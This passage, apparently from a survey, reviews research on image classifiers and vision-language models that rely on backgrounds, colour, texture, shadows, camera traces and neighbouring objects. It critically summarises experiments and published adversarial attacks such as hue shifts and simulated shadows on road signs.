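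Carter and colleagues found that classifiers trained on whole pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were as accurate and slightly more confident when shown only 5% of a picture's pixels. They also asked four people to classify these fragments and concluded that people could not make out meaningful features in them. New classifiers trained only on the fragments lost little accuracy, and the same held on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels. The ImageNet fragments often lay along the edge of the picture, where there is usually more background than object.

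These results are weaker evidence of what a classifier uses when it is given the whole picture. One network scored 94.8% on fragments selected for it, but three other networks scored 26–29% on the same fragments. The procedure keeps the pixels that best support the first network's original answer, so the choice of pixels can itself carry information about that answer. The experiment does establish that a classifier can be right without recognising the object.

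### Vision-language models

The networks in these older studies learned from a fixed list of labels. Many newer classifiers are vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. To use CLIP as a classifier, researchers write a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a cow", and pick the label whose sentence is most similar to the image. They call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training images for the task.

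A zero-shot model cannot learn the skewed pairings of objects and backgrounds in a particular training set like Waterbirds, but pictures on the web also have skewed pairings. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, accuracy fell from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water.

CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset, tests the same weakness without montages. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided by whether the background is common or uncommon for that animal. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP models classified the animals reasonably well on common backgrounds and significantly worse on uncommon ones. The photographs are unedited, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes, so cut edges cannot have confused the models.

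In natural photographs, the background is rarely the only thing that changes. An animal that usually lives on snow may be photographed from a different distance or in a different season when it stands on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on the background can't fully account for the gaps originally reported for CounterAnimal. A newer test in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) uses the same set of generated backgrounds for all 33 of its object classes. This removes differences between the animals' usual habitats, but the images are artificial again.

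How much a model depends on the background also varies with the task. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), CLIP performed best overall on Spawrious, a dataset that pairs four dog breeds with six kinds of scenery, followed by Qwen3-VL, a conversational model. The paper attributes their results to the many dogs in the models' training data and to the lack of a strong link between breed and scenery. Bulldogs and corgis are about equally likely to be in a desert, whereas a duck is much more likely than a woodpecker to be on a lake.

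### What scale, data and architecture change

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) audited 194 vision-language models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, used as zero-shot classifiers. One of the tests was UrbanCars, a set of montages in which a car appears in front of an urban or rural scene, next to a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Car type, scene and second object can be combined in eight ways.

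ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. The last model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers, so the surroundings were misleading it.

To find out which design choices matter, the team calculated rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the larger model always does better, and 0 would mean that size makes no consistent difference. Parameter count had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. For the number of training images, the correlations were 0.59 on ImageNet and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

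It would be easy to conclude that larger models are no better at coping with strange backgrounds. But when the team separated the pictures by which cue contradicted the car type, the benefit of size depended mainly on the second object:

| What contradicts the car type | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
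| Only the background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the second object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

When only the background was wrong, larger models outperformed smaller ones almost as consistently as when everything matched. Their advantage shrank when the second object was wrong.

Larger models often have newer designs and better data, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower. However, the larger model did better on UrbanCars in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13. Many of these comparisons also share a model, because they include every pair within 11 sets of matched models. The average decline comes entirely from models trained on Google's WebLI dataset.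 In the other 17 comparisons, the larger model was about 1.5 points better on average. Increasing a model's size therefore doesn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy, but the evidence that it does harm is weak.

The case for better data is also less clear than the abstract suggests. Sarridis and colleagues report that carefully selected training data raises worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points over unfiltered data of similar size. That figure compares models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set, which averaged 78.7%, with models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, which averaged 54.1%, but the models also differ in design. Another dataset, DataComp-1B, is a filtered selection from the same kind of web data as CommonPool-1B. Average accuracy on ImageNet was 77.3% with the filtered data and 54.0% without filtering, but worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 62.0% with both. When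 the team kept the model's design fixed and changed only the dataset, larger and curated datasets still tended to do better. The choice of filter seems to matter, and a filter that helps on ImageNet does not necessarily help with misleading surroundings.

How much a model relies on backgrounds depends partly on how finely it divides the image. Most of these models cut the picture into square patches before processing it. In seven matched comparisons, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six cases, and by 6.8 points on average across all seven. Higher image resolution raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points on average. Neither smaller patches nor higher resolution clearly helped on CelebA, where the face fills most of the picture. A plausible reason is that finer patches help when the object is small compared with the scene.

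### Classifiers built from image generators

The method of choosing a label can also affect how much the background counts. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, studied classifiers made from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step according to a text. To classify a picture, one adds known noise ε to it and asks the model to predict that noise with each label's sentence cₖ as the text. The label is the one that gives the smallest error on average over many noise levels t:

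label = argminₖ E‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, cₖ)‖²

Here zₜ is the noisy image in the model's compressed format and ε̂ is the predicted noise. The error is a sum over the whole image, so a large background can contribute more to it than a small object.

The team compared Stable Diffusion 2, a public image generator, with a CLIP-style model that uses the same text encoder. They tested both on pictures from 20 ImageNet classes.

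| Background | Diffusion classifier | CLIP-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated to fit the label | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Altered in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

With altered backgrounds, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by 15 and 19 points. Fathi and colleagues write that the CLIP-style model lost about 2 points, but the accuracies they report amount to losses of 5.5 and 7.4. The comparison also depends on whether we measure points lost or the relative increase in errors. Altered texture multiplied the diffusion classifier's errors by 3.2 and the CLIP-style model's by 4, a larger factor because the CLIP-style model made few errors to begin with.

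The two models differ more clearly on pictures without a background. Removing the background hardly affected the CLIP-style model, but the diffusion classifier lost 10 points even though nothing in the picture contradicted the label. Maps of the prediction error also support the proposed mechanism. In pictures with a background, more of the error fell on the background than on the object at every noise level. A newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, had a similar weakness, and its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 26.7% when the texture changed. The two generators are hard to compare, though, because Stable Diffusion 3 started with low accuracy and they differ in training data and size.

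### How people use context

People also use the background to recognise things, especially when the object is blurred or distorted. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless think that their classifiers relied on backgrounds more than people do on the same images. They infer this from people's ability to recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures, rather than from a test of people and classifiers on the same montages. The inference is reasonable for clear pictures, where people hardly need the background, but it gives no number to compare with the gaps measured for classifiers.

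Camera-trap pictures are a harder case, because many show an animal at night, behind a bush or partly outside the frame. Beery and colleagues note that biologists who can't identify an animal in one picture often look at an easier one from the same sequence and follow the animal's movement between them. This kind of context is less risky than scenery, since the neighbouring pictures usually show the same animal. It also helped the classifier, whose error at new locations fell from 41.0% to 34.5% when the team took the most confident answer from each sequence.

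## Colour, texture and lighting as misleading cues

Swapping the background changes colour, texture, lighting and nearby objects all at once, so it doesn't show which of them the classifier was using. Researchers have therefore also studied these cues separately. Colour is the easiest to control, because one can recolour an image without moving its edges.

### Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, pale strokes on a black canvas. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a task with two labels and two colours. They needed a test for their training method, which looks for cues whose link to the label stays the same in every environment. They prepared each image in three steps:

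1. They gave digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. They flipped this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. They coloured the digit red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colours with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the second step, a network that reads every digit correctly still gets a quarter of the labels wrong.

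| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses only colour | 80% and 90%, on average 85% | 10% |
| Rule that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained on the coloured digits | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The log-odds formula for cows and camels applies here too, since colour and shape are independent given the final label. In the two training environments together, the odds of indicating the correct label are 17 to 3 for colour and 3 to 1 for shape. When the two disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule for these environments uses colour alone. In the test environment, colour is right in fewer than 4% of disagreements.

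No rule based on colour and shape can average more than 85% accuracy in training, so the network must have memorised some of the wrongly coloured images to reach 87.4%. A classifier that used shape for about one image in nine and colour for the rest would be expected to have the same test accuracy as the network.

In Coloured MNIST, the network learned the cue that was more reliable in its training data, so the result doesn't show that networks prefer colour to shape. A better test of preference is a dataset in which both cues are reliable. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a version of CIFAR-10 that gives each of the ten classes its own tint. A standard network scored 16.45% on this shortcut test, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, although it reached 94.84% on ordinary CIFAR-10. This agrees with the experiments of Shah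 and colleagues, in which networks ignored a complex cue when a simple one was enough.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their texture, such as fur or skin, or by their shape. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. A ResNet-50 labelled one of these images, a cat with the skin of an elephant, "Indian elephant" with a score of 63.9%.

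The team combined photographs of 160 objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures from the same 16 categories to make 1,280 conflicting images. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The team then calculated what share of the answers matching either the shape or the texture matched the shape.

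| Who classified the images | Share of shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks could classify ImageNet pictures without learning shapes. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the pictures, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When they repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the patch network reached only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, which showed that the architecture could learn shapes when the training data required it.

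Later researchers have questioned how much the original result depends on the object. Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the cat with elephant skin also has elephant skin behind it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this gives texture an unfair advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole image. They also point out that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

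*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) compared the original images with versions without background texture. Removing the texture increased ordinary networks' share of shape answers by as much as training on repainted pictures did on the original images. Some of the apparent preference for texture therefore comes from the surroundings. But a plain background also makes the outline easier to see, so the increase does not measure the effect of background texture alone.

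Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shapes, such as the outline of a part. A ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62% on the shuffled pictures, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

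The shuffling result is good evidence that the older network could not classify the images by texture alone, since shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact. The comparison with smoothing is less convincing because, by the team's own measurements, a similar setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the squares, and the network was not trained on images with such edges.

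Vision-language models give more shape answers on the original conflict images than ResNet-50 does. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that the share of shape answers ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% when models chose from a list of labels. The share was about 60% for CLIP, which supplies the image-processing part of many of these models. Changing only the instructions moved the share as low as 49% or as high as 72%. Newer systems have since replaced the models tested, which included GPT-4V and the first Gemini Pro Vision.

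It is hard to tell how much current models rely on shape or texture, because the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers is a poor measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers scores 80%, the same as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels count. On the conflict images, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape on average 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time when all their labels counted, but 20% and 30% when only a preselected group did. The shape share calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40% for the same networks and images.

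Many of the images are also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues measured how well 88 people agreed about the shapes and textures. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team's replacement test shows shape and texture in separate, clearer images, and the same kind of network recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The shapes and textures come from different classes, such as clocks and strawberries, so these figures don't show which cue the network would follow if both were in one picture. The evidence supports a more modest claim than the one from 2018, namely that texture could mislead older networks, partly through the background, and that newer training reduces networks' dependence on any one local cue.

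### Hue shifts

An adversary can use the same weakness by changing an object's colours while leaving its shape recognisable. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value (brightness). They then changed the hue H and saturation S of every pixel by the same amounts and kept the value V:

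H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1, S′ = clip(S + δ_S, 0, 1), V′ = V

Here "mod 1" takes the hue back to the start of the wheel after a full turn, and "clip" keeps the saturation between 0 and 1. The attack draws the hue shift δ_H at random, starts the saturation shift δ_S at zero and allows larger saturation changes with each attempt. It stops when the predicted label changes or after 1,000 attempts. The attack is black-box and needs only the classifier's labels.

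| Network | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained to resist small pixel changes | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained with randomly shifted colours | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The low accuracy depends on searching for a colour change that fools the model. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of the images, but an adversary who keeps trying different colour changes nearly always finds one that works. Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, succeeded 35.4% of the time. Training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection, because hue shifts change pixels far more than the changes used in that training.

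Hosseini and Poovendran judged from sample images that the objects were still recognisable, as a green horse or a purple car would be, but they did not test this with viewers. Their attack also works only on image files. No lamp could reproduce it in a real scene, because the shift that turns red into green also turns green into blue.

Because the shift recolours both the object and its surroundings, the result doesn't separate their effects. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes later attacks that treat parts of the picture differently. One of them, ColorFool, recolours sky, water, plants and people less freely than everything else, because viewers have firm expectations about their colours. In many photographs, the attack could therefore change the object's colours more freely than the scenery's.

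### Shadows on road signs

An attacker can change an object's appearance by casting a shadow on it, without access to the image file. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, looked for shadows that make a classifier misread road signs. They modelled a shadow as a triangle on the sign and multiplied the lightness of each pixel inside it by a factor, leaving the colour unchanged. In a sample of 400 photographs with real shadows, the average factor was 0.43, so they used this value for their main results.

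The team placed the triangle using particle swarm optimisation, which starts with many candidate triangles and repeatedly moves each one towards the best positions found so far. The best positions are those that most reduce the classifier's score for the correct sign. This is also a black-box attack, but it requires the classifier's scores as well as its label.

| | US signs (LISA) | German signs (GTSRB) |
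|---|---|---|
| Success rate with typical shadows (k = 0.43) | 98.23% | 90.47% |
| Average number of queries per success | 91 | 127 |
| Success rate with faint shadows (k = 0.70) | 72.71% | 66.73% |
| Success rate after training with random shadows (k = 0.43) | 59.07% | 74.43% |

These attacks were untargeted and used simulated shadows, and the tests excluded signs that were already dark or in shadow. Training with random shadows lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the signs.

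For the physical tests, the team chose triangles that also worked after simulated changes in distance, angle, brightness and blur. Outdoors, they used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a US "speed limit 25" sign and filmed the sign while approaching it. The classifier misread all 220 frames, 95.91% of them as "speed limit 35". A car could ignore occasional errors by taking a majority vote over many frames, but that would not correct errors this frequent. In a dark stairwell lit by a torch, the classifier misread between 95% and 100% of the frames for each of four signs.

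The physical evidence is limited to these five videos. In the outdoor test, the team marked the sign by hand in every frame, so they tested only the classifier, not the system that would first find the sign. The attack needs one strong light source, and several lights or an overcast sky would weaken it. A fixed piece of cardboard also works only for a while, because the sun moves. In a simulation with eight German signs, Zhong and colleagues timed the shadow for 8:30 in the morning, and the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes.

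The adversary in this attack changes something near the sign, but the camera records a darker sign. The table compares what each of the four manipulations changes in the image.

| Manipulation | Object | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Tint in Coloured MNIST | Recoloured | Unchanged |
| Conflicting texture | Repainted | Repainted |
| Hue shift | Recoloured | Recoloured |
| Simulated shadow on a sign | Partly darkened | Unchanged |

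Changing an object's colour, texture or lighting alters how the object itself looks, so none of these changes is an adversarial background, whether chosen or computed. Fathi and colleagues, however, isolated the surroundings by altering only the colour of the background.

### Taking an object's colour from its surroundings

The colour around an object can also affect what a model reports about the object. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They made images in which a single object or a few characters fitted inside one of a model's image patches, then asked the model to identify the contents, give their colour and count them.

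The models named colours much less accurately when the characters and their background had different colours, and their wrong answers tended to match the background. In one example, a model described a digit 9 as green. It still answered "green" when the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but its answer changed when they recoloured the area around the digit. The researchers also compared the model's internal representation of the digit's patch with the words in its vocabulary and found nothing related to green at any layer, which suggests that the answer came from neighbouring patches.

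The test set has only 70 images, and its objects are tiny, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake with a car or a cow that fills much of the picture. The models got the colour wrong but may still have recognised the object. Such an error would cause a wrong label only where colour decides between labels, for example between a ripe and an unripe tomato.

### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people. Cameras and image software leave slight patterns in the pixels, which depend on the lens settings, the sensor and file compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that these patterns are related to what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. A network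 can learn to use such patterns as cues to what a picture shows, just as it can use grass.

One study recompressed the ImageNet training pictures with 22 different JPEG settings. It assigned one setting to each class and varied how many of the class's pictures received it. About 45 of the 1,000 classes share each setting, so the compression narrows down the possible labels but doesn't determine which one is correct.

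As the link between JPEG setting and class became stronger, a simple classifier could predict the setting more accurately from the network's internal representation. The network also became better at registering other traces, including the make of the camera, although only the compression had been linked to the classes. When the link was strong, the network recognised fewer objects in the original test pictures. Compressing those pictures in the same way as the training pictures increased the number it recognised, which shows that it was using the compression to identify objects.

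The natural links between JPEG settings and classes are much weaker than the strongest artificial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, their strength is 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to JPEG traces, as expected, but their training also differed in other small ways, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence that these links cause the sensitivity.

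The researchers measured networks' sensitivity to compression and camera traces by giving correct and incorrect matches different compression settings, or by comparing photographs from different kinds of camera. A change of camera can therefore act as a distribution shift even when the object, its surroundings and the light stay the same. Randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and converting some to greyscale during training made networks much less sensitive to both kinds of trace. The researchers did not use the traces to attack a classifier.

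## Fooling a classifier with a real background or an ordinary object

The simplest way to fool a classifier by changing an object's surroundings is to replace the background with a real photograph of another place. The object keeps its own colours and texture, and the adversary only chooses the photograph, without computing any new pixel values.

Let x be the original picture, b a photograph of a background, and m a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else. The new picture is

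x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·b

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so x′ shows the object where m is 1 and the new background b where m is 0. The adversary tries different photographs as b and keeps one that makes the classifier answer wrongly.

### Three ways to count successes

Suppose a classifier gives these answers for three objects on three backgrounds:

| Object | Lake, from a picture of a duck | Flower, from a picture of a bee | Road, from a picture of a truck |
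|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | cow | bee | cow |
| Dog | dog | bee | dog |
| Camel | duck | camel | camel |

Three of the nine answers are wrong, so the average error is 33%. The flower fools the classifier on two of the three objects, a success rate of 67%. Every object has at least one background that fools the classifier, so the classifier can be fooled on 100% of the objects.

For N objects and K backgrounds, let eᵢⱼ be 1 if background j fools the classifier on object i, and 0 otherwise. Then

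average error = (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

success rate of background j = (1/N) · Σᵢ eᵢⱼ

share of objects that some background fools = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ eᵢⱼ

The average error is never higher than the success rate of the best background, which is never higher than the share in the last line. An adversary who puts up a single backdrop without knowing which object will appear in front of it can hope to fool the classifier 67% of the time. To reach 100%, the adversary has to know which object is coming and find a background for it. That share can't fall as the adversary tries more photographs, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many they tried.

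### The worst backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues ran this search on ImageNet-9, their set of photographs in nine broad classes. They counted a success only if the classifier answered with the class of the picture that supplied the background, for example "insect" for a dog in front of scenery from an insect picture. At least one background achieved this for 87.5% of the objects. Other wrong answers did not count, so the share of objects that could be mislabelled by changing the background may be higher.

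The team also measured how well each background worked by itself. The best insect background made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, while most of the others fooled it far less often. For 66.55% of these objects, at least one insect background fooled the network, so all the other backgrounds together added less than 15 percentage points to the best one's result. The errors cluster on certain objects, presumably ones that are hard for the network to recognise.

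The same kind of network mislabelled 24.4% of objects on randomly chosen backgrounds. Misleading backgrounds were rarer in unedited pictures. In about 3% of these, a network trained on the original ImageNet-9 gave the whole picture the background's class but recognised the object on another background.

Some of the errors in the search could come from the pasting. In the comparison with matching backgrounds, though, pasting lowered this ResNet-50's accuracy by only about 6 points on average, while the wrong scenery lowered it by 14.

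The worst-case search has no such control. It looks for any composite the classifier gets wrong, even if an unlucky edge caused the error. Counting only errors in which the classifier predicts the background's class excludes most accidental errors, but if they were spread evenly over the eight wrong classes, one in eight would still count as a success.

These results are from 2020. Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, made similar composites to test newer architectures, including vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches. They pasted ImageNet objects onto real scenes, textures and plain or noisy backgrounds. They also collected human ratings of image quality, which could help show whether a model fails mainly on badly pasted pictures.

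An adversary who knows where a class usually appears may not need to search. Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, mapped which parts of a picture influenced an ImageNet network called VGG-11. For the black-and-gold garden spider, only 11% of the influence fell inside the box around the main object, and most of the rest fell on the web. They then pasted a deer's head onto a photograph of a web. The network had labelled the web as a web and the deer as a hartebeest, but it labelled the combination a black-and-gold garden spider. This is only one picture, but it shows that a background can make a network name an absent object that usually appears there, even when the network has a label for the background itself.

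### An elephant in the living room

An adversary can also leave the background alone and add an ordinary object. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tried this on object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object they find. They used pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects.

The team cut an elephant out of one picture and pasted it at various positions in a picture of a living room. In some positions, one of the best detectors of the time missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not touch. A cup and a book disappeared from the detector's output, and the label on a chair changed to "couch".

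The detector also made mistakes when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to another place in the same picture. They tried this because an elephant in a living room is an unfamiliar combination, which might explain the earlier errors. When they pasted a copy of a cow near a television, the detector labelled the cow's foot a remote control.

To see how often this happens, the team moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position, they compared the boxes for the original objects before and after the edit and scored the match from 0 to 1. The score fell when boxes moved, changed label or disappeared. They counted a position as affected if its score was below a chosen threshold.

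| Positions included | Affected, threshold 0.5 | Affected, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% | 22.4% |

At the looser threshold, the share of affected positions falls by more than three quarters when the pasted elephant covers no other object. Most of the larger changes therefore seem to come from occlusion. The comparison may slightly overstate the effect of occlusion, because an elephant that covers nothing also tends to be farther from the other objects. The figures also leave out how often the detector missed the elephant itself.

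Even the remaining 4.5% may not come from a learned link between objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the sharp edges of the cut-out and a clean-up step in which the detector discards overlapping boxes. Because of this step, a change to one box can affect its neighbours. Ordinary classifiers don't have this step, so this part of the result doesn't carry over to them.

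Another suggested cause is that pixels around an object get mixed into the evidence for its label. The team tested this on a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3, a different detector, had labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. Blanking the background inside the box as well changed it to "cat". When the team then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The cat's pixels stayed the same throughout, so its surroundings caused the changes, although random noise is not a familiar setting for dogs.

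Newer detectors also miss some objects. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors that look for whatever a written prompt describes, using street photographs to which an image generator had added objects. Whether Grounding DINO, one of these detectors, missed an object depended more on the object's location than on its type. Even when the added object was always a robot, the misses clustered in certain parts of the road. Moving an object changes both its immediate surroundings and its position in the frame, so this result doesn't show that the surroundings caused the misses.

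### Taking objects away

Removing an object avoids occlusion, since nothing new covers the remaining objects. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed one object at a time from COCO pictures and filled the gap with a neural network trained to paint plausible background. They left very large objects in place because the network could not fill holes that large convincingly.

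They tested a classifier that gives a separate score to each of 80 kinds of object. For an object c, the scores should satisfy

S_c(picture without one of c's neighbours) ≥ S_c(picture without c)

A picture that still contains a keyboard should get a higher keyboard score than one with the keyboard removed. In one example, however, the score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and the monitors left in, but 1.99 with the monitors removed and the keyboard left in.

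The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases. That figure counts a failure if removing any one neighbour reverses the order, so crowded pictures have more chances to fail. Using the average score over all neighbours, the figure was 24%. Computer mice had the worst result, with violations in about 95% of cases, even though the classifier was good at ranking pictures with a mouse above pictures without one in the ordinary test, with an average precision of 0.88 out of 1.

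The rule compares scores from two edited pictures, so a violation does not necessarily mean that the label is wrong. It is also reasonable for a classifier to rely somewhat on neighbouring objects. A mouse may cover very few pixels in a picture of a desk, and the keyboard next to it is good evidence that it is a mouse.

The painted patches are another possible cause. Shetty and colleagues argue against this using a second kind of model, which labels every pixel. Removing cars significantly changed how well it outlined roads in 21% of pictures and sidewalks in 22%, but most combinations of removed and remaining objects showed no such effect. If the patches themselves were causing the changes, removing any object should have a similar effect. This is a good argument against general damage from editing, but it doesn't rule out that the painting network sometimes puts something mouse-like back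 next to a keyboard. Xiao and colleagues avoided using neural networks to fill holes because of this kind of problem.

Unedited photographs give some support for the result with cars. The average overlap between the model's outline of the road and the true road was 0.86 in pictures with cars and 0.68 in pictures without. For sidewalks, the figures were 0.67 and 0.40. Reliance on cars explains at least a small part of these gaps, because when the team also trained the model on pictures with objects removed, its scores on carless streets rose to 0.72 and 0.46, while those on streets with cars barely changed. Streets without cars may also be harder to label.

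Missing context had a modest effect on the classifier in real photographs. The team trained one version only on pictures with two or more kinds of object, then tested it on pictures with just one kind. Its mean average precision was 0.58, against 0.62 for the version trained on all the pictures. It also scored 0.02 lower on pictures with several kinds of object, probably because it had about a quarter fewer training pictures, so the missing context probably explains only part of the 0.04 drop.

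More recent models still have this problem. Sarridis and colleagues audited 194 vision-language models and found that larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones when a second object conflicted with the label.

### Unedited photographs selected for error

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unedited photographs that fool classifiers and called the collection ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran the pictures through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a picture if either network recognised the object in any of ten crops, or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and picked clear pictures by hand.

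For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of those. ImageNet-A thus came from searching existing scenes for failures, whereas the search over backgrounds made new scenes. The error rate on ImageNet-A doesn't measure how often classifiers fail on ordinary photographs, because the team discarded about 89% of the dragonfly photographs at the first step.

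The networks that did the filtering fail on ImageNet-A by design. The more informative result is that other networks failed too.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% |
| EfficientNet-L2 with extra training pictures | 83.7% |
| People (estimate) | about 90% |

Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal pictures of these classes. The CLIP score comes from *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites the score for EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on many pictures from outside ImageNet. Li, Li and colleagues warn that training pictures from the internet may come from similar sources to those in ImageNet-A. This could also be true of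 CLIP, so part of the improvement may come from training on the same or similar pictures. Still, models trained on web-scale data correctly classify most of the photographs that fooled the classifiers of 2019.

Some of the mistakes Hendrycks and colleagues found seem to come from the surroundings. Classifiers linked feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Other mistakes had different causes, such as confusing thin radiating lines with harvestmen, a group of long-legged arachnids. A swimming alligator was labelled a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. ImageNet-A therefore mixes misleading backgrounds with unusual poses, colours and textures.

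### Small objects and large backgrounds

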